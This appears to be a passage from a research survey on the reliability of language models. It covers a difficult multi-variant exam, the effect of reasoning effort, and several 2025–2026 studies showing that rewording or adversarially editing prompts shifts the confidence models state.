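The group deliberately made the exam difficult for models by keeping only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed. Pictures appear in 58% of the prompts, and errors of visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers. The nine best models got 83% to 97% of the families without pictures entirely right. People working without tools answered 91% of the original prompts correctly on one attempt, so many would probably fail a test that required 16 right answers out of 16.

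More reasoning effort can make a model much more reliable, depending on the task. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised the share of mathematical and symbolic families it got entirely right from 55% to 98%, but raised the share of visual families only from 67% to 70%. Reports of a model's reliability should therefore state the effort setting as well as the model's name.

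The exam also shows how hard it is to write good variants of a question by hand. Kelly and colleagues had 251 families left after removing questions that people found difficult. They then removed 115 of these in a quality check because of ambiguous prompts, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task. Studies that use a language model to write the paraphrases, as Errica and Hua did, also risk changing the meaning, so some of the changes they count may be correct responses.

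### Confidence stated in words

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its words, or by asking it how sure it is. Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities, so only the second method is available. Editing the prompt can change the confidence a model states without changing its answer, much as perturbing an image can change a classifier's confidence without changing the label.

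Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, edited multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions to lower the confidence that Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 stated. One method replaced words with synonyms, and another combined random synonyms, swaps of neighbouring words and deletions. Each method tried a series of edits and kept those that reduced the stated confidence.

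| Result, averaged over models and ways of asking | Synonyms | Random word edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with lower confidence | 29% | 43% |
| Average fall, those questions only | 18.5 points | 17.6 points |
| Average fall, all questions | 5.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Answer changed, if originally right | 22% | 42% |

The program searched for harmful edits, so ordinary typing errors would probably have less effect. Even so, the figures are only lower limits on the worst case. The changed answers also make the confidence scores harder to compare, since the second score may refer to a different answer from the first.

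The effect of rewording depended heavily on how the model was asked for its confidence. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 gave an average confidence of 94.7% when asked directly, and replacing words with synonyms lowered it to 94.4%. When the model had to give a confidence for each step of its reasoning and then an overall figure, the same change lowered the average from 69.5% to 62.4%. Confidence was more stable under the direct method, but it gave users little information because it was about 95% for nearly every question.

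*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) kept the answers fixed and reworded only the request for the probability that an answer was true. For a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model, the stated probability moved by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. If a company has a person check every answer below 80%, rewording the request would change which answers get checked.

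Rewording the prompt had no consistent effect on how well the models' confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. One paraphrase slightly improved DeepSeek's ranking, while both rewordings worsened Sonnet's. The two models had only nine and eight confirmed errors, though, so these differences are uncertain.

Rewording the question that asks for a model's confidence seems to change its stated confidence more than rewording the instructions for answering. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) scored the robustness of stated confidence, with higher scores meaning less change, at 0.986 when the answering instructions were reworded and 0.913 when the confidence question was. The first score was higher on all four sets of questions.

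Changing the answer scale alters a prompt more than rewording it does. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of asking a model for its confidence: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, so a model should answer only if p is above two thirds. Stating 80% confidence and then passing is therefore inconsistent. The paper concludes that stated confidence varies with the format and isn't a stable property of a model.

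Rewording a prompt can also make it harder to extract a model's confidence from its responses. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that after one paraphrase, a program could extract a confidence from fewer than 1% of Mistral-7B's responses on two of five datasets, and from 5% on a third. A tester who drops the unreadable responses may be left with a small, unrepresentative sample.

Among the responses the program could read, the models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. When the prompt asked for a percentage instead, this gap changed by less than 10 points for four of the five models. Because their overconfidence was fairly insensitive to the wording, the models would have done well on a test that measured only sensitivity.
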